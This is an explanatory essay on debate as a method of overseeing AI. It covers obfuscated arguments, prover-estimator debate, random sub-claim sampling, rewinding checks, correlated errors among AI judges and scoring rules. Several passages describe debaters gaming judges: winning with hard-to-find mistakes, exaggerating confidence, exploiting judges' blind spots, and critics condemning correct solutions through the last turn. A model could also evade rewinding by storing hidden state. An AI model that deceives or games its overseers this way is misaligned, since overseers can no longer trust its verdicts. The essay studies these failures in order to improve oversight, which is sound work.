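The judge learns very little from checking a few steps. Suppose an honest argument has 1,000 true steps, an obfuscated one has 999 true steps and one false one, and the judge initially considers both kinds equally likely. If ten randomly chosen steps turn out to be true, the chance that the argument is honest rises from 50 percent to about 50.3 percent. To reach 90 percent, the judge would have to check almost 900 steps.

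If a mistake would have been easy for the opponent to find, their failure to find one is some evidence that the argument is sound. This is true of the proof that a number isn't prime, because people who understand the mathematics can quickly tell whether a step is right. Mistakes in the claims about where the factors are would be hard to find, so the same failure is much weaker evidence there. The judge would need to know which kind of argument they are looking at, and the honest debater may not be able to show them.

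### Rejecting arguments that could hide a mistake

A judge could refuse to accept any long argument that a single mistake would ruin. This would stop obfuscated arguments from winning, but it would also rule out any true answer that only such arguments support.

How serious this problem is depends on how many such answers there are. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough. They argued that experts are often right to be 90 percent confident in an answer, but can much less often write down an argument for it that a layperson can verify at every step.

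In 2025 Barnes was less sure. Counterexamples seemed easy to find, and Barnes mentioned one from Christiano about AI systems that learn to translate without seeing any translated texts. Such a system might recognize a correct translation from patterns in an enormous amount of text, without having a short argument that it is correct. But cases like this could be relatively rare.

Some people would say it is reasonable to distrust fragile arguments anyway. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim supported by 50 out of 99 papers, where one bad paper would overturn the majority. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their later protocol to reject fragile arguments too, because it has no way to separate the true ones from the false ones. Rejecting them seems sensible for a collection of loosely related studies, but it is a larger sacrifice in mathematics or programming, where long chains of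 reasoning often depend on every step.

### Debating whether the argument is suspicious

A reader of the 2020 post suggested that the honest debater should start a new debate about whether the other argument is obfuscated. According to the reply, this is the obvious next step, but an expert's reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend. A physicist who has solved many problems might feel that one approach will get messy and another will be cleaner. A judge who hasn't solved those problems has no way to check that feeling.

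*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes a more objective test. Bob asks a fresh copy of Alice a new question that resembles her sub-claims but whose answer he secretly knows. In the factoring example, he can multiply two primes he has chosen and ask whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. If the copy confidently says no when one of his primes is in that interval, Bob has shown that Alice claims to know things she doesn't.

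The test works only if Alice can't tell Bob's question from a real one. Otherwise she could make up answers about RSA-2048 and admit ignorance about Bob's number. One commenter asked why she wouldn't say "I don't know" to every test question. The reply was that this answer would count against her only if the test questions were known to be about as hard as the original ones, and that nobody knew how to state this condition usefully.

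Bob also can't always make a question with a known answer. Suppose Alice's sub-claims are about whether some input gives one particular hash. Bob can't work backwards from the hash to an input, so he is no better at finding one than Alice is. If he can choose the hash himself, he can easily pick an input first and calculate its hash. The post doesn't settle which real arguments are like the easy case.

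### Writing everything out, or refusing to decide

Another reader proposed that both debaters write a complete argument in language the judge can understand before the debate starts. The honest debater could then quote a passage that contradicts another or has no support, and the dishonest debater would have to produce the supporting sentences.

The response on behalf of Barnes and Christiano was that this works and is close to how debate would probably run in practice. But it limits debate to arguments short enough to write down in full. In complexity theory terms, debate would then cover the class MA instead of PSPACE. MA contains the problems where a computer that can make random choices can quickly check a written proof. The 2023 protocol for doubly efficient debate has the same limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that, for a pull request, Alice would have to document how and why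 every piece of her code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

If it is practical for the debaters to write out every step, there may also be less need for a debate. Barnes and Christiano point out that a model trained to imitate a human checker could read the whole proof and look for flaws.

Anthropic suggested in 2023 that a debate could end undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case. The judge would then not have to reward an argument just because nobody found its mistake. This keeps a liar from winning, but an honest debater with a long argument may also get no decision, which brings back the problem of forced draws.

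### A correct verdict for the wrong side

When Bob guesses wrong about which sub-claim is false, Alice can win the debate even though her answer is false. The final claim is clear and true, and the judge correctly says so, which means a more accurate judge would give the same verdict.

The verdict on the final claim is therefore only as informative as Bob's search. The table shows how much a ruling for Alice should change the judge's confidence in the original answer, assuming that the judge starts at 50 percent and always rules correctly on the final claim, and that Alice always wins when her answer is true.

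| Chance that Bob would reach a false claim if Alice's answer were false | Chance that Alice's answer is true |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 1 in 1,024 | 50.02% |

All five debates could look identical to the judge. The final claim may be equally simple and easy to check in each, and the judge cannot tell from it whether Bob knew which sub-claim was false or was guessing.

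In training, Alice would receive the reward for a false answer in 1,023 debates out of 1,024, and would learn to produce more arguments of the same kind. Debaters win when nobody can find their mistakes, so the reward favours confusing arguments even if no debater intends to confuse anyone or knows that the arguments are obfuscated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suspect that training would tend towards obfuscation in some settings, because it emerged in the physics debates without anyone planning it.

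## Can better rules for choosing the sub-claim solve this?

In earlier protocols, Bob has to guess if he can't find the false sub-claim, and he usually loses. Two newer protocols require less of him. In prover-estimator debate, Bob only estimates how likely the sub-claims are to be true, and Alice has to find a mistake in his estimates. In a protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026, Bob still guesses, but Alice loses if her argument is so fragile that guessing would be hopeless.

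### Bob gives probabilities and Alice picks the claim

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reversed the usual roles. Alice, the prover, splits up the claim and also chooses which sub-claim to debate next. Bob, the estimator, never has to point to a mistake. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the correct answer is yes. The system draws yes or no at random using Bob's probability, and Alice gets a small starting reward if the draw matches her answer.
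2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false sub-claims is. The system draws one combination at random from his estimates and works out whether it would make the larger claim true.
4. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction. If she said "about right", nothing happens.
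5. Alice picks a sub-claim. Bob's probability for it is now the one in dispute, and they go back to step 2.
6. After d rounds, the judge rules on the final claim. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the ruling, and in which direction.

Bob's reward is always the opposite of Alice's. Suppose he gave a claim a 30 percent chance of being true, and Alice says this is too low. She gains 0.7 if the draw makes the claim true and loses 0.3 if the draw makes it false. As long as Bob's new estimates agree with his old one, the claim comes out true 30 percent of the time and her average gain is zero. To gain on average, she has to know that his estimates are inconsistent, and in which direction.

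The protocol multiplies these amounts by a weight that grows by a factor of ρ every round, where ρ measures how quickly small errors add up. If ρ is 4 and Bob's estimate for each sub-claim is off by at most 5 percentage points, the resulting error on the larger claim is at most 20 points. With three rounds, the weights are 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, then 1 for the judge's ruling. The starting reward is 1/256.

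In code review, this would let Bob ask for tests instead of having to find a bug, since a reviewer can often tell from the structure of the code where bugs are likely. Alice would then have to supply enough tests to make the code believable even if Bob has some doubts about each one.

### A hidden flaw stops paying off

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten sub-claims, all of which must be true for her argument to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, Bob would have to guess which one to challenge, and he would lose nine times out of ten.

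Bob can now say that each sub-claim is 90 percent likely to be true, and that they are certainly not all true. Alice picks a sub-claim and says that 90 percent is too low. Nine times out of ten she is right and gains 0.1, but one time in ten she is wrong and loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. If she hides a flaw the same way in the next round, Bob's estimates will be off by at most one percentage point when he is wrong about a true sub-claim.

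This depends on Alice not knowing where the flaw is. If she knew, she could always pick a true sub-claim and collect 0.1 (times the weight for that round). Replying to a comment about this case on his 2025 post with Brown-Cohen, Irving said the protocol needs Bob to know what Alice knows. That is plausible if both are copies of one model and Bob can see Alice's reasoning. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, Irving expects she could steer through arguments in ways Bob can't defend against.

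### Why Bob can't just doubt everything

Bob could cause problems for honest debaters by giving every claim a low probability, so the rewards have to penalize unjustified doubt. Suppose Alice's answer is true but Bob gives it only a 20 percent chance. This lowers her starting reward by 0.8/256 on average, or about 0.003.

To keep his answers consistent, Bob has to misjudge at least one sub-claim by 20 points or more, since he was off by 80 and ρ is 4. Alice knows the right answers, so she picks that sub-claim. If Bob is off by exactly 20 points, he has to be off by 5 points in the next round and 1.25 points in the one after that. By then the judge is about to rule and the weight is 1, so Bob loses 0.0125, four times what he saved at the start. If he stops being consistent earlier, he is penalized for the inconsistency in that round.

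Proofs about debate usually have two parts, called completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest debater with the right answer can win. Soundness means that a dishonest debater can't win with a wrong one. For prover-estimator debate, both are statements about average rewards:

- **Completeness:** If Alice can answer all her sub-claims correctly and her argument is robust enough, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
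- **Soundness:** Whatever Alice does, some Bob can hold her average reward to roughly 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions that she answers correctly.

With the numbers above, an Alice who is always right earns at least 1/256 per debate, and an Alice who is right half the time earns about half that against a good enough Bob. Only completeness requires a robust argument.

The proof of soundness shows only that a good enough Bob exists. It builds his strategy by starting with rough probabilities and adjusting them whenever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. Each adjustment requires the true answers, which nobody has, so no one could run this procedure. Training would have to find a similar strategy some other way.

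Bob's strategy can also be very large, because he has to give a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims. Its size grows slightly faster than 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims. The value of 2^(3q) is about 33,000 for five sub-claims, about a billion for ten, and a 90-digit number for the 99 papers in Li and colleagues' example.

### The error in the 2025 version

These guarantees come from the July 2026 version of the paper. The 2025 preprint's definition of a robust argument caused an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are now co-authors.

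The old definition used conditional probabilities, such as the chance that the tenth sub-claim is true given that the first nine are. The corrected one uses marginal probabilities, the chance that each sub-claim is true on its own. These can be very different. If exactly one of the ten sub-claims above is false, the tenth has a 90 percent chance of being true on its own, but no chance if the first nine are true.

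Suppose all ten are true, and a dishonest Bob claims that one is false but that he doesn't know which. Measured by the conditional probabilities, he is completely wrong about the tenth, but an honest Alice who picks a single sub-claim can show only that he was off by 10 points. The corrected definition counts this as a small error that overturns the whole claim, so it treats Alice's argument as fragile.

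### Drawing a sub-claim at random

Three months later, Li, Xun and Chen published a different protocol with Brown-Cohen. Li and colleagues require robustness in the same sense, but they use it more directly. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote, and on a limit for ρ. Then:

1. Alice answers the original question.
2. She splits her claim into sub-claims and says whether each one is true. If her answers don't lead to her claim under the agreed rule, she loses.
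3. Bob calculates how sensitive her argument is to mistakes. If the result is above the limit, she loses.
4. Otherwise Bob draws one sub-claim at random, using weights from the same calculation. Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.
5. After d rounds, the judge answers the final claim. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

In step 3, Bob calculates the sensitivity, ρ, by giving each sub-claim a weight of zero or more. Any set of mistakes that would overturn the larger claim must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights that meets this condition. Mathematicians call it fractional block sensitivity.

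Suppose a claim stands if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. She would lose her majority only if at least 17 of those 66 didn't support it. Bob therefore gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, and the total weight, ρ, is about 3.9. With two thirds of a very large number of papers, ρ approaches 4, the figure Li and colleagues use. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake would remove the majority. Each of the 50 then needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

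| Alice's argument | Mistakes needed to overturn it | Sensitivity ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All 99 papers support the claim, and a majority is enough | 50 | 2.0 |
| 66 of 99 support it | 17 | 3.9 |
| 55 of 99 support it | 6 | 9.2 |
| 50 of 99 support it | 1 | 50 |
| All 99 sub-claims have to be true | 1 | 99 |

In these examples, every sub-claim that matters has the same weight, but weights can differ. Suppose Alice's claim requires the same majority of 66 papers and one key assumption about the data. The assumption gets a weight of 1 because the claim fails without it, and ρ rises to about 4.9. Bob now picks the assumption about 20 percent of the time and any particular paper about 1.2 percent of the time. If he picked evenly from the 67 sub-claims that Alice says are true, he would pick the assumption only 1.5 percent of the time.

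Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together to do this, and doesn't need to know anything about the papers. If he knows that one of the papers is bad, he can choose it right away, because the proof that an honest Alice wins holds for any choice he makes.

### 191 debates instead of 970,299 claims

To see why this catches liars, suppose Alice's current claim is false but her answers to the sub-claims support it. Correcting her mistakes would overturn the claim, so they have a total weight of at least 1. All the weights add up to at most ρ, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of her mistakes.

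If he does, Alice starts the next round defending another false claim, and the same reasoning applies. Each round contributes a factor of 1/ρ, so the chance that she is still defending something false after d rounds is at least ρ^−d. If she is, the judge rules against her. If she tries to escape by giving a fragile or inconsistent argument, she loses sooner.

With 99 sub-claims per round and three rounds, the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 final claims. If ρ is 4, one run of the debate catches a false answer at least 1 time in 64. Repeating the debate 191 times, with new random draws each time, is enough to catch a false answer with 95 percent confidence. The judge then rules on 191 final claims, about 5,000 times fewer than in the full tree.

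An honest Alice with a robust argument wins every run, so in theory a single loss shows that her answer is false. This test works only if the judge almost never makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejected 1 percent of true final claims, an honest Alice would have about an 85 percent chance of losing at least one of 191 runs.

One run per question might be enough for training, but the reward would have to make up for the low chance of catching a lie. If Alice earns 1 point for an answer that survives and 0 for admitting she doesn't know, a lie that the judge catches 1 time in 64 is worth telling unless the penalty for getting caught is more than 63 points.

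Both protocols become less useful as debates get deeper. Each extra round divides the honest prover's guaranteed reward by ρ in prover-estimator debate, and divides the chance of catching a lie by ρ in Li and colleagues' protocol.

| Sensitivity ρ | Rounds | Guaranteed reward in prover-estimator debate | Chance that one run of Li and colleagues' protocol catches a false answer | Runs for 95% confidence |
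|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1/16 | 1 in 8 | 23 |
| 4 | 3 | 1/256 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 4 | 5 | 1/4,096 | 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 |
| 2 | 10 | 1/2,048 | 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 |
| 4 | 10 | About 1 in 4 million | About 1 in 1 million | About 3.1 million |

A guaranteed reward of 1/256 is small compared with the up to 1 point that Alice can gain or lose in the judge's round, so a training algorithm would need many debates to detect its effect. Bob's estimates also have to be precise enough that Alice can't offset this reward by exploiting their errors, and the size of his strategy grows with the square of that precision.

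### Comparing the guarantees

The two protocols accept exactly the same kind of argument, but Li and colleagues can promise more about what happens.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues' protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the next sub-claim | Alice | Bob, at random |
| What Bob needs to know | About as much as Alice | How the sub-claims combine |
| What happens to false answers | They lower Alice's average reward | Repeated runs catch each one with high probability |
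| Where the guarantee holds | On average over many questions | On every question |
| Type of equilibrium | Stackelberg | Dominant strategy |

Because the theorem's guarantee is only an average, Alice could be wrong about a few unusual questions without losing much reward, and those could be the questions that matter most. By contrast, Li and colleagues' protocol has at least a ρ^−d chance of catching a false answer to each question, however rare the question.

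In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses the best reply to it. In prover-estimator debate, whether a strategy is good for Bob depends on what Alice does, so he has to keep adapting as she changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Bob several times for each time Alice learns, to give him a chance to catch up. This may be hard in practice, since *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that agents in such games settled on degenerate strategies.

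A dominant strategy is good whatever the other player does. Bob can calculate his weights from the argument in front of him, without studying Alice's habits, and they work even if she is far more capable than him. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable. That seems reasonable, but their paper contains no training experiments. The calculation is easy for a majority vote but could be hard for a complicated rule, because the number of sets of mistakes Bob has to consider can grow exponentially with the number of sub-claims.

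### Could another rule do better?

Li and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, no protocol can do much better than theirs. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker. The checker sees the whole claim tree, can talk to Alice without limit, and can ask for human judgements on up to m final claims, choosing each one after seeing the previous answers.

Under any protocol, the checker rarely looks at some of the final claims. If the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ at every step, some set of mistakes would overturn the original answer while giving the checker at most an m/ρ^d chance of noticing, where m is the number of judgements it makes and d is the number of rounds. To be right 95 percent of the time, the checker needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d judgements, which is 58 for ρ = 4 and three rounds. Li and colleagues' protocol needs 191, so another protocol could reduce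 the checker's work by about two thirds at most.

The proof assumes that the final claims are all different, since otherwise one answer could settle many of them. It also treats human judgement as an oracle, as the 2023 protocol does, so even Bob can learn what a person would say only by asking. In practice, Bob may know a lot about which papers are unreliable or where programmers usually make mistakes, and could use this to search more efficiently. The theorem doesn't rule that out, but it means any gain in efficiency would have to come from what Bob knows rather than from a better way of sampling.

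Better methods exist when the judge's answers have more structure. If a low-degree polynomial gives all the answers, Chen and colleagues' method needs only one query, even for a fragile computation. Two different polynomials of this kind disagree almost everywhere, so a lie about one answer shows up in nearly all the others. A database can be converted into this form, but nobody knows how to convert a person's opinion of a contract. Li and colleagues think that would require being able to "read the code" of human judgement, which they consider implausible.

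### If the argument is robust, is Bob still necessary?

Chen and colleagues showed that the judge doesn't need a second debater if an argument is robust. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) propose a more efficient way to judge without one in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. Their method resembles cross-examination. A single model works through the entire computation and keeps it in memory. The judge asks about one small part, restores the model to its state just after it finished the computation, and asks about another part. The model can't adjust its answers to fit together because it doesn't remember the other questions.

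Guan and colleagues tested this on computations that relied on up to 67 million judgements, using a small image classifier as the judge. The checker typically requested only about 76 of those judgements and had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a wrong result. The method doesn't assume that any model is honest, but it fails if the model can save information for later use somewhere that the judge doesn't reset.

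It also requires a fixed description of the whole computation at the start, and the model has to carry out every step. Recursive debate is therefore still useful when the full argument would be too long to produce. Neither approach helps with fragile arguments.

### What about long proofs?

The main objection to all of these methods is that many good arguments are fragile. A long mathematical proof, for example, fails if any step is wrong. Barnes commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that any argument in which errors can accumulate is "out".

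That comment was about the 2025 version, which required errors to shrink from one round to the next. The corrected version lets them grow by a factor of ρ, so it allows such arguments but doesn't make them easier to check. Suppose Alice splits a proof with 1,024 steps in half ten times. Both halves have to be right each time, so ρ is 2, and after ten rounds the chance of catching a single mistake is 1 in 1,024, the same as if Bob guessed blindly. Splitting the proof into more parts each round doesn't help, because ρ rises with the number of parts.

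Extra evidence for each step doesn't help much either. The 2025 version included a proof that claims with enough independent evidence have robust arguments, but the proof relied on the old definition. Suppose each of the 100 steps now rests on what most of several studies found. The argument still fails if most of the studies behind one step are wrong, and Bob doesn't know which step that is. Under the new definition, ρ is between 100 and 200. More studies protect against random errors in individual studies, but that is a different problem.

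Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that we should be suspicious of fragile arguments when they depend on fuzzy human judgements. Similarly, researchers who combine many studies often check whether their conclusion still holds when they leave out any one study. If an argument has 1,000 steps and human judgement is right about each one 99.9 percent of the time, the chance that it is right about all of them is only 37 percent, so a judge can reasonably distrust such an argument.

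The reply works less well when the individual steps are very reliable. Mathematicians can partly avoid this problem because a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a formal proof without debate. The difficult cases are long arguments whose steps are reliable but need a person to judge them. For example, a company may want to know that none of the 1,000 functions in a program contains a backdoor. Alice could make a robust argument that at least 900 are safe, but that is a different claim, and an attacker needs only one backdoor.

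This is why Barnes didn't think prover-estimator debate solved the examples from the original 2020 post on obfuscated arguments. Barnes suggested looking for a protocol that tests whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one, as mathematicians often do when they read a proof. Neither of the new protocols does this. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving, who co-wrote the prover-estimator paper, said of obfuscated arguments, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." Li and colleagues' protocol came out after the interview, but it excludes the same arguments.

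How much this matters depends on how often a true answer has at least one robust argument, since Alice needs only one. Jacob Pfau, replying to Barnes, proposed a way to study this. Two debaters who can see a textbook's proof of a theorem would argue about whether the proof uses some other theorem, in front of a judge who can't see the proof. A dishonest debater could describe a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in that case.

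## What are the risks of letting one verdict decide the whole debate?

Even if the debaters reach the right sub-claim, the judge has to rule on it correctly. Prover-estimator debate and Li and colleagues' protocol both assume the judge will. In the pull request debate, a judge who misreads the version number gives the win, and the training reward, to the wrong side. The earlier rounds can't correct the mistake, because only the last one counts.

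Letting the last round decide the whole debate strongly rewards a debater for finding an opponent's error. abramdemski considered a judge who instead listens to the debate and says which original answer seems more likely. Suppose this judge can add only two numbers at a time, and the debaters disagree about the sum of a long list. They split the list until one pair is left, and the judge sees that Alice has added that pair wrongly. This shows that Alice made a false claim, but not that Bob's total is right. An honest judge might still be undecided, so Bob would gain little from finding the error.

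### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

The harm from a judge's mistakes depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose judges rule wrongly on 20 percent of final claims, at random. If five judges rule independently and the majority decides, the verdict is wrong only when at least three of them are wrong, which happens about 6 percent of the time.

Training averages out random mistakes even without a vote. If the honest debater should win every debate but the judge errs 20 percent of the time, the honest debater still wins 80 percent of them. Honesty therefore earns a higher average reward, although the training algorithm needs more debates to detect the difference.

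Suppose the final claim is that a heavy ball and a light one fall equally fast in a vacuum, and all five judges believe heavy things fall faster. The honest debater loses five votes to none. More judges with the same belief would only make the result look more certain, and more debates would teach the system to say what the judges already believe. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) that the biases of human evaluators can cause systematic errors in oversight methods.

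AI judges often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time on the main dataset. It would have been right about 94 percent of the time if the models had kept their individual error patterns but voted independently. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time.

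Kohli estimates that the nine votes contained as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. The formula is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With r = 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6 independent votes. The human annotators did better by the same measure, scoring between 4.0 and 5.8 on three datasets.

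Better models' mistakes aren't necessarily more independent of each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was right 93.3 percent of the time, compared with about 98 percent for three independent judges with 92 percent accuracy.

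Mixing strong and weak judges made their errors more independent in this test and slightly improved the verdicts. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a group of six frontier models, the group became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges instead of 1.9, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. The vote of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone was still more accurate than that of the mixed group.

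These tasks are probably harder than looking up a version number, and people sometimes disagree about the right answer. Judges may share fewer mistakes about very narrow claims. Even so, agreement among several AI judges is weaker evidence for a verdict than it seems.

### Looking for the judge's blind spots

A judge who is wrong about only a few claims may still be easy to fool, because the debaters influence which claim the judge sees. Suppose judges reliably get 2 percent of final claims wrong, and a dishonest debater can think of 50 different arguments, each ending in a different claim. If the 50 claims are independent and every error would help the debater, the chance that judges get at least one wrong is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. To get that chance below 5 percent, judges would have to be wrong about at most about one claim in a thousand.

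The numbers are made up, but the problem doesn't depend much on them. Asking five judges instead of one doesn't help with claims that all of them get wrong. The debater doesn't need to understand the judges' weaknesses to exploit them, because training rewards whichever arguments win.

Bob can use the same trick against a true answer. If Alice's honest argument has 625 final claims and judges reliably reject 2 percent of true ones, there are about a dozen claims on which Bob can win unfairly, and he only has to steer the debate to one of them. Li and colleagues' guarantee that an honest Alice wins no matter which sub-claim Bob chooses therefore holds only if her argument contains no true claims that the judge reliably rejects.

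This makes a judge's average accuracy a poor guide to how it will do in training. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure concentrates mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* (2026) describes something similar in training runs where critics learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh language, partly by exploiting the last turn, and the judge rejected more and more of those solutions.

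A judge should have fewer blind spots on narrow claims than on long arguments, unless the claims are unclearly worded. But debaters can choose from many narrow claims, and the ones they settle on may be very different from those used to test the judge.

### Why winning should not be all that matters

So far, each final claim has been either true or false. In many debates, the debaters can give only probabilities, and a simple win-or-loss verdict then rewards them for exaggerating.

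Barnes and Christiano give an example in which a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true. The honest debater says 98 percent, and the dishonest one says 99.99 percent. If the claim turns out to be true, 99.99 percent looks like the better answer. The dishonest debater therefore wins 98 percent of the time by overstating its certainty.

The proposed solution is a proper scoring rule, which scores probabilities so that people do best on average by reporting what they believe. One such rule scores a debater by the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what turned out to be true. The table compares the scores of the exaggerated answer and the honest one.

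| Outcome | How often it happens | Dishonest score minus honest score |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 98% | ln(0.9999 / 0.98) = +0.020 |
| The claim is false | 2% | ln(0.0001 / 0.02) = −5.298 |
| Average | | −0.086 |

Over 1,000 such debates, the dishonest debater gains about 20 points from the 980 true claims and loses about 106 from the 20 false ones. It still wins 98 percent of the debates, so Barnes and Christiano train debaters to maximise their average score instead of their chance of winning.

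Other proper scoring rules also favour the honest answer, but not always by enough to matter. If the penalty is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), the exaggeration lowers the debater's score by only about 0.0004 points per debate, which might be too small to affect training. The logarithmic rule can instead penalise too heavily. A debater who says 100 percent and is wrong gets an infinite penalty, so in practice somebody would have to set a limit.

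Debaters' probability estimates are often scored against the judge's verdict, which may be wrong. If judges accept a particular true claim only 97 percent of the time, a debater gets the best average score by saying 97 percent, or zero if judges always reject it. A scoring rule stops debaters from exaggerating how likely the judge is to agree with them, but it can't correct the judge's mistakes.

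### Having to be 99 percent sure

Narrowing a debate can also make an error harder to see when the argument combines many uncertain claims. In the prime-counting example, the error became easier to see because it stayed the same size while the range shrank.

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano expanded trees of honest arguments for their physics questions. At the ends of the branches, the largest disagreement was over whether a claim was about 100 percent or 96 percent likely to be true. A dishonest debater doesn't need a larger disagreement to cast doubt on the conclusion. If a conclusion depends on 17 independent claims and each is 96 percent likely to be true, there is only about a 50 percent chance that they all are.

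The judge now has to decide whether a claim is almost certain or merely very likely. Suppose the honest debater says 99.9 percent and the dishonest one says 96 percent, and the judge uses their own degree of belief to calculate each answer's expected score under the logarithmic rule. The honest answer gets the better expected score only if the judge is at least 98.9 percent sure of the claim. If the honest debater says 99.99 percent instead, the judge has to be at least 99.3 percent sure.

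Barnes and Christiano wrote that judges often needed to be at least 99 percent confident to favour the honest side, and that this requirement is probably unreasonable. Someone who has just read a few sentences about buoyancy may think a claim sounds right but reasonably leave a 5 percent chance that they have misunderstood it. With a 99 percent threshold, that doubt makes the dishonest debater win. The honest debater could try splitting the claim further, but this may only divide the disagreement into smaller pieces.

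### Answers that depend on each other

Giving a separate probability for each claim can also force an honest debater to contradict themselves. Suppose the dishonest debater argues that A and B are both true and together refute the honest answer. The honest debater has good independent reasons to think their answer is right, so they know that A and B can't both be true, but not which one is false. If they give each claim a 50 percent chance, they seem to accept a 25 percent chance that both are true.

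Under Barnes and Christiano's rule, debaters answering a question assume the answers that the question's author gave to the earlier questions. The honest debater can then say that A has a 50 percent chance of being true, and that B has no chance of being true if A is. The chance that both are true is then correctly zero.

The conditioning rule also works for longer arguments. Suppose exactly one of an argument's ten claims is false. If the debater gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true and treats the claims as independent, the implied chance that all ten are true is 35 percent. Under the rule, the debater says 90 percent for the first claim, about 89 percent for the second if the first is true, and so on down to zero for the tenth if the first nine are true.

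This lets the honest debater express their doubt consistently, but it doesn't tell them where the mistake is. It may also make the judge's job stranger, because if A is false, the judge has to decide how likely B would be if A were true. In a physics debate, that could mean reasoning about something impossible. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives a related reason to doubt that debate will work for research that is hard to judge: existing protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

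### A slip in a good argument

An honest debater can be right about the answer and still write a claim they can't defend. This happened in Barnes and Christiano's honest argument about three icebergs. The debater hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support one of the claims, and would have had to go back and discuss all the forces on the iceberg, including gravity and buoyancy from both water and air.

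If a debater has a 2 percent chance of making a mistake in each claim, an argument with 30 claims has about a 45 percent chance of containing at least one. A judge who weighed the whole argument might forgive the mistake. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a skilled opponent can make it the subject of the last round.

The 2020 rules let debaters concede small inaccuracies, but this doesn't help if the rest of the argument depends on the inaccurate claim. That July, Christiano described rules that return to the earlier question after settling a later one. These would give the debater a chance to repair the argument. Letting one verdict decide the whole debate is harsher, but it has an advantage, because losing over one mistake teaches debaters to write arguments that hold up everywhere. It may also teach them to avoid true answers that take many claims to explain.

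### When the debate runs out of rounds

A depth limit can leave the judge with a claim that is still too hard. If a debate about the primes up to a million has to stop after ten halvings instead of 20, the judge has to say how many of almost 1,000 numbers are prime, and is still guessing even though the debaters may have done everything right. Raising the limit would make the last claim simpler, but it might then take many repeated runs to reach the error.

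Debates can also stop early because neither debater challenges anything. In the discussion that abramdemski started, Christiano suggested that the judge should then assume each statement could survive a debate of the remaining length. An unchallenged statement deserves more trust with five rounds left than with one, and with none left the lack of a challenge is no evidence for the statement.

Early in training, debaters miss good objections, so an answer that survives debate may still be wrong. Even later, it is unclear what to do if two conflicting answers both survive. Christiano called this "basically the open research question". The hope was that judges could draw stronger conclusions as debates got longer.

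### What does a concession mean?

Judges also have to interpret objections that a debater has conceded. If a debate ended early because no challenged objections remained, Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that they would more likely than not have accepted each conceded objection, and that they would have accepted no other obvious objection. The team was fairly sure that these instructions were wrong.

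For example, a dishonest debater who has a 10 percent chance of winning gains by raising any objection that has a better than 10 percent chance of succeeding, even if it is probably wrong. The honest debater will challenge the objection only if that gives them a better chance of winning than conceding does.

Suppose the objection would succeed 15 percent of the time. Challenging it gives the honest debater an 85 percent chance of winning the debate. If conceding it leaves them with an 88 percent chance, they should concede. As instructed, the judge then assumes that the objection was probably valid, even though they would have rejected it 85 percent of the time.

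But if the judge takes concessions that seriously, conceding might leave the honest debater with only a 60 percent chance of winning, so they should challenge the objection after all. What a concession means therefore depends on when debaters choose to concede, which depends on what judges think a concession means. Training might settle on a convention, but that convention might not be accurate.

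### Assuming that one debater is perfectly honest

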